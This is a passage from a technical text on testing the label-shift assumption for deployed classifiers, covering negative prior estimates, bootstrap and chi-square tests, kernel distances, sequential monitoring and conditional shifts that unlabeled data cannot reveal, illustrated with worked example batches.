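Small negative estimates are not unusual. If a batch contains no positives, the adjusted count is negative about half the time. With 1,000 target cases and 500 source cases per class, it falls below −0.045 in about 1 in 20 such batches. In one of Tasche's simulations, which had label shift built in and used 10,000 cases per sample, the true prior was 1% and the adjusted count was −0.1%.

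Maximum likelihood never returns a negative prior. For batch C it returns exactly zero, and a monitor who sees only the zero might conclude that the disease has disappeared. Tasche gives a condition that distinguishes a real absence of disease from an impossible answer. Let R be the density ratio of positives to negatives, which in the example is 1/7 for a low score, 1 for a medium score and 7 for a high score. The likelihood has a peak strictly between 0 and 1 only if the averages of R and of 1/R over the target cases both exceed 1. R averages exactly 1 among the source negatives, and adding positives raises the average, so no mixture of the source classes has an average below 1. In batch C the average of R is 0.66. The monitor can compute that average even if the software reports only the final prior.

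### How repairs hide the warning

Software rarely reports a negative prior. Vaz and colleagues trim the ratio estimator to the range from 0 to 1, or with several classes replace the estimates with the nearest set of valid priors. Trimming makes sense if the goal is estimation, because a prior of zero is always closer to the truth than one of −0.083, and without trimming the estimator's theoretical variance can be infinite.

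Sipka and colleagues have a more principled repair. They find the valid priors that make the observed prediction counts most probable, which avoids inverting the matrix. They trained a network on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested it on a balanced one. Its accuracy was 34.3% without correction. Correcting its predictions with the priors from plain inversion lowered that to 19.0%, while the constrained version gave 33.6%, or 35.9% with a soft confusion matrix. With a thousand classes and few validation images of each, we should expect negative values, and repairing them is sensible.

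Shrinking the estimate has a similar effect. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) pull the estimated weights toward 1, the value for no shift, when the samples are small. In batch C, halving the estimated shift changes the weight for the positives from −0.83 to +0.08. The corresponding prior is 0.8%, which looks ordinary for a rare disease.

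All of these repairs discard the sign that label shift may have failed. An older one, described by Sipka and colleagues, does so while estimating the error. It recomputes the priors on many resampled versions of the data and discards the versions that give invalid answers. For batch C, with 500 source cases per class, only about one version in 2,000 would be valid. The method would base its answer on those few, even though the share it discarded is more informative.

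The monitor can keep the repaired prior for later calculations and the raw one, with its standard error, for checking the label-shift assumption.

### An empty confidence region

With several classes it is harder to say how negative a weight must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, because the errors in all the entries of the confusion matrix combine. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, provide a tool that was meant for another purpose. They compute a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and for every prediction share in the target data. Their confidence region consists of all non-negative weights that solve the equations for *some* values inside those intervals. They prove that it can be written as a set of linear inequalities:

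C̄w ≥ q̲, C̲w ≤ q̄, w ≥ 0,

where C is the confusion matrix, q the vector of prediction shares, and the bars mark the upper and lower ends of the intervals. If the chances that the separate intervals miss their targets add up to δ, then under label shift the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the sample size.

This theorem gives a test of label shift, though Li and colleagues do not present it as one. An empty region cannot contain the true weights, so under label shift it occurs with probability at most δ. A monitor who rejects label shift whenever the region is empty therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most δ. Standard linear programming software can check whether any weights satisfy the inequalities. When the region is empty, Li and colleagues set the weight of the offending class to zero and continue, the same repair as before.

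For batch C, suppose the source sample has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and the intervals are exact binomial with δ = 0.05. The small number of high scores limits the weight of the negatives to at most 1.05, but the large number of other scores requires it to be at least 1.10. Giving the positives any weight widens this gap, so the region is empty and the test rejects label shift.

The test is conservative, however. With 500 source cases of each class, the false-positive rate is less certain and the region is no longer empty, even though the high share is still 3.0 standard errors too low. The test uses six intervals, each wide enough to keep the total error at 5%, and together they rule out less than one direct comparison would. A non-empty region is therefore only weak evidence for label shift, although an empty one is strong evidence against it.

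A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how a wide region can absorb a violation. They generated data from five overlapping classes and then, in the target data, inflated the variance within every class by 20%. Their measure was the coverage of prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With the true importance weights, coverage was only about 87%, because correct weights cannot repair changed class-conditional distributions. Sets that allowed for every weight in the confidence region did better at first, and then lost the advantage as the samples grew:

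| Sample size | Label shift holds | Label shift violated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 87.5% |

With 500 cases, the violation did not visibly reduce coverage because the region's extra width compensated for it. The simulation did not measure how often the region was empty, so it provides no direct evidence about the test's power. But a region wide enough to maintain coverage despite a violation will usually also be non-empty.

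Li and colleagues also tried their method on street photographs, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers made up 0.15% of the objects in one city and 3.8% in the other, a weight of about 26. Coverage stayed below 90% even with the true weights, so they think the label-shift assumption was probably violated. They needed labels for the Boston images to detect the low coverage.

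### Conflicting answers

In batch B every estimate is possible, but the estimates do not agree. The high share gives a prior of 0.25 and the low share gives 0.42. The gap between them is

(0.70 − 0.45)/0.60 − (0.25 − 0.10)/0.60 = (0.30 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.167.

The 0.30 on the right is the share of medium scores in the batch, and the 0.20 is the share that label shift requires. The two estimates differ by the excess share of medium scores divided by 0.60, so their difference directly measures the violation of the mixture condition.

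The same holds for any two ratio estimators. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two functions, and d₁ and d₂ the differences between their class means. Consider the combination

h = g₁/d₁ − g₂/d₂.

Dividing by d₁ and d₂ makes the class means of each part of h differ by exactly 1. These differences cancel, so h has the same mean among positives as among negatives. Under label shift, h must also have that mean in the target data, whatever the prior is. The gap between the two estimates equals the difference between the mean of h in the target data and this expected value. Comparing two estimators therefore tests one equality of the mixture condition, the one for the mean of h.

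Comparing more estimators does not necessarily add evidence. With three score levels and two classes, label shift implies only one equality that the data can violate. The gap between the maximum likelihood estimate (0.31) and the high-share estimate (0.25) depends on the same excess of medium scores, so three conflicting estimates for batch B are evidence of only one discrepancy.

### How large a gap is too large

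Economists use this kind of comparison in the *Hausman specification test*. The test takes two estimators that should converge on the same value if the model is right but may converge on different values if it is wrong, and divides the difference between their estimates by the standard error of that difference. The textbook version computes the standard error with a shortcut that requires one estimator to be the most precise possible. That assumption is doubtful when the source rates are themselves estimates and the calibration is imperfect.

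The *bootstrap* avoids the shortcut by simulating the sampling error. The monitor:

1. draws new samples of source positives, source negatives and target cases from the existing ones, with replacement and at their original sizes;
2. recomputes both estimates from these samples, including any calibration step, without trimming;
3. records the gap, and repeats this a thousand times or more.

The standard deviation of the recorded gaps estimates the standard error of the observed gap. For batch B with 500 source cases per class, it is about 0.032, so the observed gap of 0.167 is more than five standard errors from zero.

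Both estimates have to come from the same resampled data because they share the target batch and the source cases, which makes their errors correlated. Here the separate standard errors are 0.030 and 0.034. Combining them as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.045 for the gap, and the gap would seem to be less than four standard errors.

Li and colleagues object that the bootstrap is only approximate and can require thousands of refits. For a fixed classifier and a single gap, each refit takes only a few divisions, so running thousands is practical. Their concern about the approximation is fair when a class has only a handful of source cases or when the class means are very close together.

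The size of the gap does not show which estimate is correct. If the blurrier scanner caused the excess of medium scores, the prior for batch B is 0.31, because Tasche proves that maximum likelihood still finds the true prior when the density ratio is unchanged. If the 125 patients with a new disease caused the excess, the share of the whole batch with the old disease is 0.27.

### Estimators under other kinds of shift

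Tasche calculated how much the estimators' results differ when label shift fails in known ways. The source population is split evenly between two classes. Each case has a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in one class and 2 in the other. In the first altered target population, the class-conditional distributions change but their density ratio does not. In the second, the density ratio is replaced by its square root, so a given feature value is weaker evidence about the class than in the source population. The figures are for whole populations, so they contain no sampling error.

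| True prior | Adjusted count, same ratio | Maximum likelihood, same ratio | Adjusted count, weaker ratio | Maximum likelihood, weaker ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.131 |
| 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| 0.90 | 0.876 | 0.900 | 0.762 | 0.788 |

At a true prior of 0.90, the two estimators differ by 2.4 percentage points in the first population and 2.6 in the second. Maximum likelihood is exactly right in the first population, but both estimates are more than 11 points too low in the second. The gap is useful for rejecting label shift, but it can't be used to measure how wrong the estimates are, because similar gaps can accompany very different errors.

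### Innocent causes

Before attributing an impossible or conflicting answer to a violation of label shift, the monitor should rule out estimation problems. The most common is sampling noise, which the standard errors above account for if they include the error in the source rates.

A *nearly singular* confusion matrix magnifies the noise. With two classes, positives and negatives then receive almost the same predictions, so the estimator divides by a number close to zero. The medium scores in the example are an extreme case, because only sampling error would make their measured rates differ between the two classes. If those rates were 0.21 for positives and 0.19 for negatives in the held-out data, an ordinary target share of 0.22 would give an estimated prior of 1.5.

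With more classes, the matrix's smallest singular value matters. It is small if some mixture of classes produces nearly the same predictions as another. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues derive an error bound that grows in inverse proportion to this value. They note that a perfect classifier on *k* equally common classes gives a value of 1/k, while an uncertain one can give a value near zero. In small samples, the *estimated* matrix can be close to singular even if the true one is not, in which case the bootstrap estimates will be very widely spread. Merging the classes that the classifier confuses, or using a summary that separates them, usually helps more than collecting additional unlabeled data.

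Poor calibration affects maximum likelihood but not the adjusted count, so it makes the two estimates conflict in a way that a monitor might mistake for a violation of label shift. The miscalibrated classifier described earlier gave estimates of 0.38 and 0.30 for batch A, even though that batch fits label shift perfectly. Held-out source data can settle without target labels whether poor calibration is the cause, because calibration is a property of the source distribution.

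But recalibrating can also reduce accuracy. Sipka and colleagues tested a popular method that adjusts the overall confidence and adds a correction for each class. It improved EM's results on networks trained with balanced classes. On the unbalanced ImageNet data, it cut accuracy after the EM correction from 34.6% to 27.3%. They suggest that the class-specific corrections may overfit to errors on the validation set.

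Another check is to run maximum likelihood on the same coarse score levels as the adjusted count, using the measured source rates. If the conflict disappears, the cause is in the finer detail of the scores. This could be miscalibration or a real change within the levels, for example if the "high" scores have all become less extreme. A real change is more likely if the scores are well calibrated on held-out data and the conflict returns whenever the full scores are used.

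Source rates taken from the training data can create a false conflict or hide a real one. With the overfitted training rates from the previous section, the high share of batch A gives a prior of 0.30 and the low share gives 0.42, so batch A looks much like batch B. Batch C appears possible, with estimates of 0.02 and 0.14 instead of −0.083. Measuring the source rates on held-out data rules out overfitted rates as the cause.

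### Why agreement proves little

If a two-class classifier reports only yes or no, the share of yes answers is the only data available for estimating the one unknown prior. Inversion and maximum likelihood both fit that share exactly, and so agree, whenever the resulting prior is between 0 and 1. For batch B, both methods give 0.25 if only high scores count as positive and 0.42 if medium scores count too. Someone who used only one of these definitions would see the methods agree exactly and miss the conflict between the two estimates.

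Garg and colleagues found the same pattern. When they ran maximum likelihood on the confusion matrix instead of the full scores, it was about as accurate as BBSE for every dataset, sample size and degree of shift they tried. A monitor that applies both methods to the same summary therefore gets little more information than it would from one.

Estimators that use different information can still share an error. In Tasche's population with the weaker density ratio, the adjusted count uses only which side of a threshold each case falls on, while maximum likelihood uses the exact value of the feature. In a sample of 10,000 cases with a true prior of 0.30, their estimates were 0.3447 and 0.3448. Both were more than four percentage points too high, but the difference between them was too small for any bootstrap to flag.

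Agreement between the estimators is stronger evidence if they use features that are unlikely to fail together. A new scanner may change the outputs of two networks trained on the same images in the same way, but it would not affect a classifier based on laboratory results. Comparing two priors still leaves some of the evidence unused. Two yes-or-no classifiers produce four combinations of predictions, which for two classes gives two equalities to test, and the gap between the classifiers' adjusted counts tests only one. A full goodness-of-fit test would use the joint shares of all four combinations.

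## Comparing reweighted source data with target data

A full test of label shift compares the target batch with the best-fitting mixture of the source classes, using every level of the summary. The two will differ a little even under label shift, so the test needs an estimate of how large a difference sampling error alone would produce. The procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate the target priors from the batch and convert them to importance weights.
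2. Give every held-out source case the weight of its class.
3. Measure the distance between the reweighted source data and the target batch.
4. Simulate this distance under the null hypothesis. Draw artificial source samples for each class and an artificial target batch from the fitted mixture, all at their real sizes, and repeat steps 1 to 3 on them. Do this a thousand times or more.
5. Reject label shift if the observed distance is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

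Lipton and colleagues outlined only the first three steps of such a check in an appendix. They note that under label shift the distance should be of the same order as the statistical error, but they give no threshold. An ordinary two-sample test cannot provide one, because the priors were chosen in step 1 to make the two samples look alike.

### Batch B by hand

The simplest distance is the *chi-square statistic*. For each score level, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results.

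| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in batch B | 450 | 300 | 250 |
| Expected at a prior of 0.31 | 514.3 | 200 | 285.7 |
| Contribution to chi-square | 8.0 | 50.0 | 4.5 |

The statistic is 62.5, the smallest value any prior gives. The expected medium count is 200 for every prior, so the expected low and high counts must sum to 800. The statistic is smallest when these two counts are in the observed ratio of 450 to 250, which makes the expected low count 514.3. Under label shift, the expected low count is 700 − 600π, so the prior that minimizes the statistic is π = 0.31.

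With three score levels and two classes, there is one equality to test, so the statistic has one *degree of freedom* and its 5% threshold is 3.84. The square root of 62.5 is 7.9, which is the excess share of medium scores (0.10) divided by its standard error (0.0126).

This calculation treats the source rates as known. If they come from 500 held-out cases per class, their sampling error adds to the variance of the excess:

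0.16/1,000 + 0.31² × 0.16/500 + 0.69² × 0.16/500 ≈ 0.00034.

The standard error rises to 0.0185, so the excess is now about 5.4 standard errors, equivalent to a chi-square of about 29. The source data contribute slightly more than half of the variance behind that standard error. Batch B still fails the test by a wide margin, but a discrepancy a third as large would have passed.

The best-fitting prior for batch C is zero. The expected counts are then 700, 200 and 100, and the observed counts are 750, 200 and 50. With known source rates, the statistic is 28.6. The usual threshold of 3.84 is too low here. If a batch contains no positives, the estimated prior is stuck at zero about half the time and cannot adjust to the data, so this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The correct threshold is 5.1, and batch C's statistic is still far above it. A simulation that keeps the prior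 between 0 and 1 accounts for the limit at zero without a special formula.

### The test of Vaz, Izbicki and Stern

A continuous score has no natural levels, and the result of a chi-square test can depend on where the monitor draws the boundaries. The test by Vaz and colleagues uses *cumulative distribution functions* instead, which give the share of cases scoring at or below each value. Their statistic is

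T = the smallest value, over all π from 0 to 1, of d(πF₊ + (1 − π)F₋, F),

where F₊, F₋ and F are the functions for the source positives, the source negatives and the target cases, and *d* is a distance between two such functions. One choice for *d* is the *Kolmogorov distance*, the largest gap between the two functions at any score.

In batch B, the shares at or below "low" and "medium" are 0.45 and 0.75. A mixture with a prior of one third gives 0.50 and 0.70. Both gaps are 0.05 but in opposite directions, so changing the prior would widen one of them. T is therefore 0.05. The best prior for batch C is zero, which gives 0.70 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 and 0.95 in the batch, so T is again 0.05.

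To turn T into a p-value, Vaz and colleagues simulate data that satisfy the null hypothesis:

1. They estimate the target prior, and estimate a smooth density for the scores of each source class.
2. They draw new source positives and negatives from these densities, and a new target sample from their mixture at the estimated prior. Each sample has its original size.
3. They compute T for the simulated data, searching over all priors again.
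4. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as it was in the real data.

The last line of the printed algorithm has the inequality reversed. Anyone who implements it as written will get roughly one minus the p-value and will reject label shift when the fit is good.

With 500 source cases per class, and score levels drawn directly from the measured rates, a distance of 0.05 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million batches like B, but in about 2% of batches like C. The same distance can therefore be much stronger evidence in one batch than in another, so no fixed cut-off for T would work in general. The Kolmogorov distance is also not very sensitive at the ends of the scale, because it gives the same weight to a gap of 0.05 everywhere, although shares near 0 or 1 vary less by chance. Comparing batch C's share of high scores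 directly thus gives stronger evidence than T does.

### When the test loses its power

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. Vaz and colleagues measured it in four simulated scenarios. In each, 20% of source cases and 60% of target cases are positive, the positives have the same score distribution in source and target, and a parameter γ changes the distribution of the target negatives.

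| Scenario | Source positives | Source negatives | Target negatives | Assumption holds at | Second dip in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | N(2, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 0 | γ = 2 |
| Exponential | Exp(5) | Exp(1) | Exp(γ) | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
| Gaussian-exponential | Exp(1) | N(1, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 1 | none expected |
| Beta | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 | none expected |

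N(a, 1) is a normal distribution with mean *a* and standard deviation 1. The test ran at the 5% level and rejected about 5% of the time when the assumption held. Its power was generally high for other values of γ, but the power curves had low points where the assumption was false.

Vaz and colleagues explain these dips with the counterexample described earlier, in which the target negatives look exactly like positives. The last column of the table follows from this. In the Gaussian scenario at γ = 2, every target case comes from N(2, 1), so a prior of 1 fits perfectly. The estimated prevalence is therefore 100%, although the true prevalence is 60%, and the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate. In the last two scenarios, no value of γ makes the negatives' distribution match the positives'.

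The test starts to lose power well before the two classes coincide. If the negatives in the Gaussian scenario move halfway toward the positives, to γ = 1, the smallest Kolmogorov distance with unlimited data is only 0.04, at a prior of 0.80. If they move equally far in the other direction, to γ = −1, the distance is 0.10, at a prior of about 0.39. Both changes shift the estimated prior by about 0.2 from the true 0.60, but the one that makes the classes more alike is much harder to detect, so a small T does not mean that the prior estimate is nearly right.

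### Kernel distances and classifiers

A cumulative distribution function is only practical for a single score. To compare embeddings, which may have hundreds of dimensions, the monitor can use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is close to 1 for neighboring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared distance is

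MMD² = (average similarity between two source cases) + (average similarity between two target cases) − 2 × (average similarity between a source and a target case).

If the two samples come from the same distribution, a source case is on average as similar to a target case as to another source case, and the terms cancel. To test label shift, the monitor weights the source cases in these averages. For two classes, the result is a quadratic function of the prior, so refitting the prior in every simulation takes little time. The simulations should resample source cases rather than draw from fitted smooth densities, which are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

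In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) use this distance on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. After detecting a shift, they estimate the prevalence in the new data, resample the reference set to match it, and compare the embeddings again. They attribute the shift to prevalence if the difference is no longer significant, and conclude that the images have changed if it persists.

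In their first stage, which detects any kind of shift, performance depended on the choice of summary. A test on the classifier's outputs was better at detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected less than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on embeddings from trained networks detected at least 80%.

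The second stage is close to a test of label shift, but as Roschewitz and colleagues describe it, they estimate the prevalence once and then use a standard *permutation test*, which shuffles cases between the two samples at random and measures how often the shuffled distance is as large as the real one. This test doesn't account for the prevalence having been estimated from the target data.

A third option is to train a classifier to tell reweighted source cases from target cases. If it does better than chance on held-out cases, the two distributions differ. The classifier can learn which features matter, so this method doesn't require choosing a kernel. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided it because it requires retraining for each new batch, which they consider impractical for continuous monitoring. They cite an earlier comparison on retinal images in which a classifier detected shifts better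 than MMD.

In batch B, the best such classifier would label every medium score as "target" and everything else as "source". With equal numbers of source and target cases, its accuracy would be 55%. On 500 unseen cases of each kind, that is about 3.2 standard errors better than guessing, compared with 5.4 for the chi-square test. The classifier's figure is lower partly because half the data went into training.

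| Distance | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Scores with a few levels, or bins fixed in advance | Misses changes within a bin |
| Kolmogorov | One continuous score | Less sensitive at the ends of the scale |
| MMD | Embeddings | Depends on the kernel |
| Trained classifier | Images or text, with large samples | Needs training for every batch, and uses up data |

Most software for the last two methods expects two unweighted samples. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, propose drawing a smaller sample from the source data with probabilities proportional to the weights, then applying an existing test to it. For general weights, they prove that this smaller sample has to grow more slowly than the square root of the original one. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so most of the source data would go unused.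 Under label shift the weights depend only on the class, so the monitor can instead draw source cases of each class without replacement, in the proportions of the fitted prior, until one class runs out. With 100 positives and a prior of 0.30, this gives a sample of about 330 cases.

### Other tests of the assumption

Few papers address this topic directly. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that assumptions such as label shift cannot be verified without target labels, and says that a test of how likely such an assumption is to be valid would be desirable. The test it lists for label shift, by Lipton and colleagues, checks whether the priors have changed. The test by Vaz and colleagues can refute label shift but cannot verify it.

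More recent tests mostly require labels from the target data. For example, the test for changes in the class-conditional distributions in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) shuffles cases between source and target *within* each class, so it requires every case's class label.

In *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data*, Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025) developed a bootstrap test for labels that are survival times. They studied liver transplants, with 4,509 privately insured patients as the source and 3,131 patients on the public programs Medicaid or Medicare as the target. They tested whether patients who survived equally long had similar characteristics in both groups, using the target patients' survival times, which they then hid to try out their estimator. They took the p-value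 of 0.104 as support for label shift, but this support is weak because such a p-value can easily occur when the assumption is moderately wrong.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, November 2026) presents a test closely related to that of Vaz and colleagues, but for covariate shift instead of label shift. The test reweights source cases by how much more common their inputs are in the target data, then uses the Kolmogorov distance to compare a score's distribution in the reweighted source data with its distribution in the target data. The score measures how badly a prediction misses the true outcome, so the test needs a small labeled target sample. Like the mixture test, it can refute its assumption but not confirm it, since different changes in the outcomes can leave the score's distribution the same.

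### Errors in the threshold

A test's false-alarm rate depends on step 4. The table below gives this rate for the three-level example when label shift holds, the true prior is 0.30 and the intended rate is 5%.

| How the monitor sets the threshold | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Correctly, with known source rates and a refitted prior | 5% |
| Treats a prior estimated from the same batch as known | 1.4% |
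| Treats a prior estimated from another batch of the same size as known | 14% |
| Treats source rates from 500 cases per class as exact, batch of 1,000 | 18% |
| The same, batch of 10,000 | 58% |

**Treating the estimated weights as known** can make a test either too lenient or too strict. If the prior comes from the batch being tested, it already fits some of that batch's random variation. The observed distance is then smaller than the distances in a simulation with a fixed prior, and the test misses real violations. A typical symptom is that nearly all the p-values are large. If the prior comes from another batch, its error adds to the distance and produces false alarms. Pournaderi proves a similar result for covariate shift, where a bootstrap that keeps the estimated weights fixed can have too high or too low an error rate, depending on which data produced the weights. Recomputing the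 weights in every simulated dataset fixes the problem for both kinds of shift.

Ignoring the uncertainty in the source rates becomes a worse error as the target batch grows, because only the target's sampling error shrinks. The symptom is an excess at the same score level in batch after batch. If the true share of medium scores is 0.20 in both classes but the held-out cases happened to give 0.18, every later batch will seem to have too many medium scores. Ten such alarms do not confirm one another, because they share the same error. The fix is to redraw the source samples in every simulation, as Vaz and colleagues do.

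Related cases cause a similar problem. In the mammography data used by Roschewitz and colleagues, each exam has four images. They kept the four together whenever they sampled or shuffled the data, because treating the images as independent would raise the false-alarm rate. The same applies to repeated visits by one patient.

A flexible classifier tested on the same cases it was trained on can seem to find a difference between two samples from the same distribution, because it has memorized individual cases. Choosing the score bins after seeing where the batch looks unusual causes the same problem. Repeatedly splitting the source data into random halves and comparing them can reveal the error. If a test at the 5% level rejects much more than 5% of these pairs, something is wrong with it. Maia Polo and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the combined data at random, training the classifier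 on one part, and computing the statistic and its p-value on the other.

Fitting the prior and measuring the distance on the same target batch is acceptable, as long as each simulation also uses one batch for both steps. The number of simulations limits how small the p-value can be. Maia Polo and colleagues count the real dataset along with the simulated ones, so with 999 simulations the p-value can't be below 0.001.

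### Samples that are too small or too large

A test that passes nearly every batch may have too little data to detect violations. The table gives the approximate power of the chi-square test at the 5% level, for a prior near 0.30 and source rates measured on 500 cases per class.

| Target cases | True medium share 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 24% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 76% | over 99% |
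| 10,000 | 29% | 94% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 96% | over 99% |

With 100 target cases, the test would miss a violation as large as batch B's about a third of the time. Beyond the first few thousand target cases, adding more hardly helps, because the test is then limited by how precisely the source rates are estimated. With a true medium share of 0.22 and 10,000 target cases, increasing the source sample from 500 to 5,000 cases per class would raise the power from 29% to 92%.

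A monitor should therefore calculate the test's power before relying on a passed test, and report the range of discrepancies that the data do not rule out. Batch A has exactly the expected share of medium scores, 0.20, but a 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −0.036 to 0.036. Dividing by 0.60, as before, shows that the data are compatible with a disagreement of up to about six percentage points between the estimates of the prior from the high and low scores.

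Very large samples have the opposite problem, because the test can return a tiny p-value for a discrepancy that would not change any decision. Suppose the source rates are known almost exactly and the true medium share is 0.205 instead of 0.20. With 1,000 target cases, the test rejects about 7% of the time, hardly more than if label shift held. With 100,000, it rejects about 98% of the time, although the two estimates of the prior differ by less than one percentage point.

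Setting a tolerance before looking at the batch fixes this. For instance, the tolerance might be a difference of five percentage points between the two prior estimates, which corresponds to an excess or shortage of medium scores of 0.03. The null hypothesis is then that the discrepancy is no larger than this. Batch B still fails, because its discrepancy exceeds the tolerance by 0.07, or about 3.8 standard errors.

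Some theory supports ignoring small misfits. Lecestre proves that if a small part of the target data comes from outside the known classes, the size of that part limits the error it adds to the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever those cases look like. The limit is looser when the classes are hard to tell apart. The result covers only misfit from contamination and does not provide a way to choose a tolerance. In the Gaussian scenario at γ = 1, the distance was just 0.04 but the prior was wrong by 0.20, so a small distance does not guarantee a small error.

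### Repeated tests on successive windows

Deployed classifiers usually receive cases continuously, and a monitor may test the most recent window of data every week. If label shift always holds and the weekly results are independent, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in 52 tests at the 5% level. A longer window reduces sampling error but makes the result less current, a tradeoff that Lipton and colleagues describe for estimating the priors. It can also mix old data that fit label shift with new data that do not, which delays an alarm.

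If the number of tests is known in advance, the simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction. For 52 tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.001, which requires at least 1,039 simulations per test. The correction works even when windows overlap, but it reduces the power of each test.

A *sequential test* lets the monitor check after every case. In the small example, Choi's rule for labels also works on scores, because the medium share under label shift is 0.20 whatever the prior. The monitor decides in advance to look for a medium share of 0.30 and starts with the number 1. Each medium score multiplies the number by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and every other score multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Under label shift the average multiplier is 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1, so the number does not tend to grow. As with labels, the chance that it ever passes 20 is then at most 5%, even if the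 prevalence changes from week to week.

The number typically passes 20 after about 100 cases if the cases resemble those in batch B, but it shrinks toward zero if they resemble those in batch A.

The guarantee requires the source share to be exactly 0.20, but a measured share has some error. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* gives a general bound: when the null distribution is only approximate, the false-alarm rate can rise by up to the *total variation distance* between the true and approximate distributions of all the data so far. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. It can grow with every new case, so a small error in the source rates may eventually ruin the guarantee for a monitor that runs for years.

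The monitor can avoid this by using an upper confidence limit for the medium share, say 0.23, in place of 0.20. The multipliers become 0.30/0.23 (about 1.30) and 0.70/0.77 (about 0.91). For any true share up to 0.23, the average multiplier is at most 1. The monitor then needs about 230 cases instead of 100 to detect cases like those in batch B. The chance that the confidence limit is wrong also adds to the 5%.

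This test looks only for an excess of medium scores, so it would never detect the violation in batch C, whose medium share is 0.20. To detect it, the monitor needs a second number that grows when high scores are rarer than the 10% minimum. For example, the monitor could multiply this number by 0.05/0.10 after each high score and by 0.95/0.90 after any other score. If label shift holds, the average of the two numbers also has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20, so the monitor can run both tests together and reject label shift when the average passes 20.

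## Conditional shifts that no test on unlabeled data can see

Batch A passes every test of label shift described so far, and it would still pass if thousands more cases arrived with the same shares of scores. If label shift holds, the batch has 300 positives and 700 negatives. But a batch with 500 positives, two fifths of whom now score like healthy patients, would have exactly the same scores, so nobody can tell the two apart without labels.

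### Why no test can separate them

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the target data have class priors π(y) and class-conditional distributions r(x | y), which may differ from the source distributions in any way. The probability that an unlabeled case has input x is then

q(x) = Σ π(y) r(x | y), summed over the classes y.

The probability of an unlabeled sample of independent cases is the product of these sums, so the priors and class-conditional distributions affect it only through the sums. If other priors and class-conditional distributions give the same sum for every x, they also give every unlabeled sample the same probability. A test's result depends only on the source data and the target inputs, so the test rejects equally often under either set of distributions.

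Suppose one of the two situations satisfies label shift. A test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time there, so it also rejects at most 5% of the time in the other situation, where label shift doesn't hold. Neither a larger sample nor a different statistic helps, because the two rejection probabilities are equal at every sample size and for every function of the inputs.

Unlabeled data can therefore reveal a label-shift violation only if the target inputs violate the mixture condition. Given enough source and target data, a suitable test will detect any violation of that condition. Inputs that satisfy it are consistent with label shift for some set of priors, even if the class-conditional distributions have changed.

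For two classes, the condition for invisibility has a simple form. Let p₊ and p₋ be the source distributions of positives and negatives, and d₊ and d₋ the changes in them. If the true prior is π, a conditional shift is invisible when some prior π̂ between 0 and 1 satisfies

π d₊ + (1 − π) d₋ = (π̂ − π)(p₊ − p₋).

The left side is the average drift, weighted by class size, and the right side is the effect of changing the prior from π to π̂ with no drift. A shift is invisible when its average effect on the inputs looks like a change in prevalence, and the monitor will then report π̂ instead of π.

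### Hidden readings of batch A

The table gives four complete accounts of batch A, each of which produces 520 low, 200 medium and 280 high scores in 1,000 cases. For the accuracy figures, only a high score counts as a positive prediction.

| Reading | Prior | Positives (low, medium, high) | Negatives (low, medium, high) | Disease among low scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.30 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 6% | 84% |
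| Positives drifted | 0.50 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.46 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 33% | 68% |
| Both classes drifted | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.657, 0.20, 0.143 | 12% | 78% |
| Covariate shift | 0.15 | 0.05, 0.13, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.21, 0.19 | 1.6% | 81% |

In the second row, for example, high scores make up 0.50 × 0.46 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.28 of the batch. The share of positives with a high score has fallen from 0.70 to 0.46, but this drop can't be detected from the unlabeled scores. A clinic that sent home everyone with a low score would send home 30 sick patients if label shift held and 170 if the second row were true.

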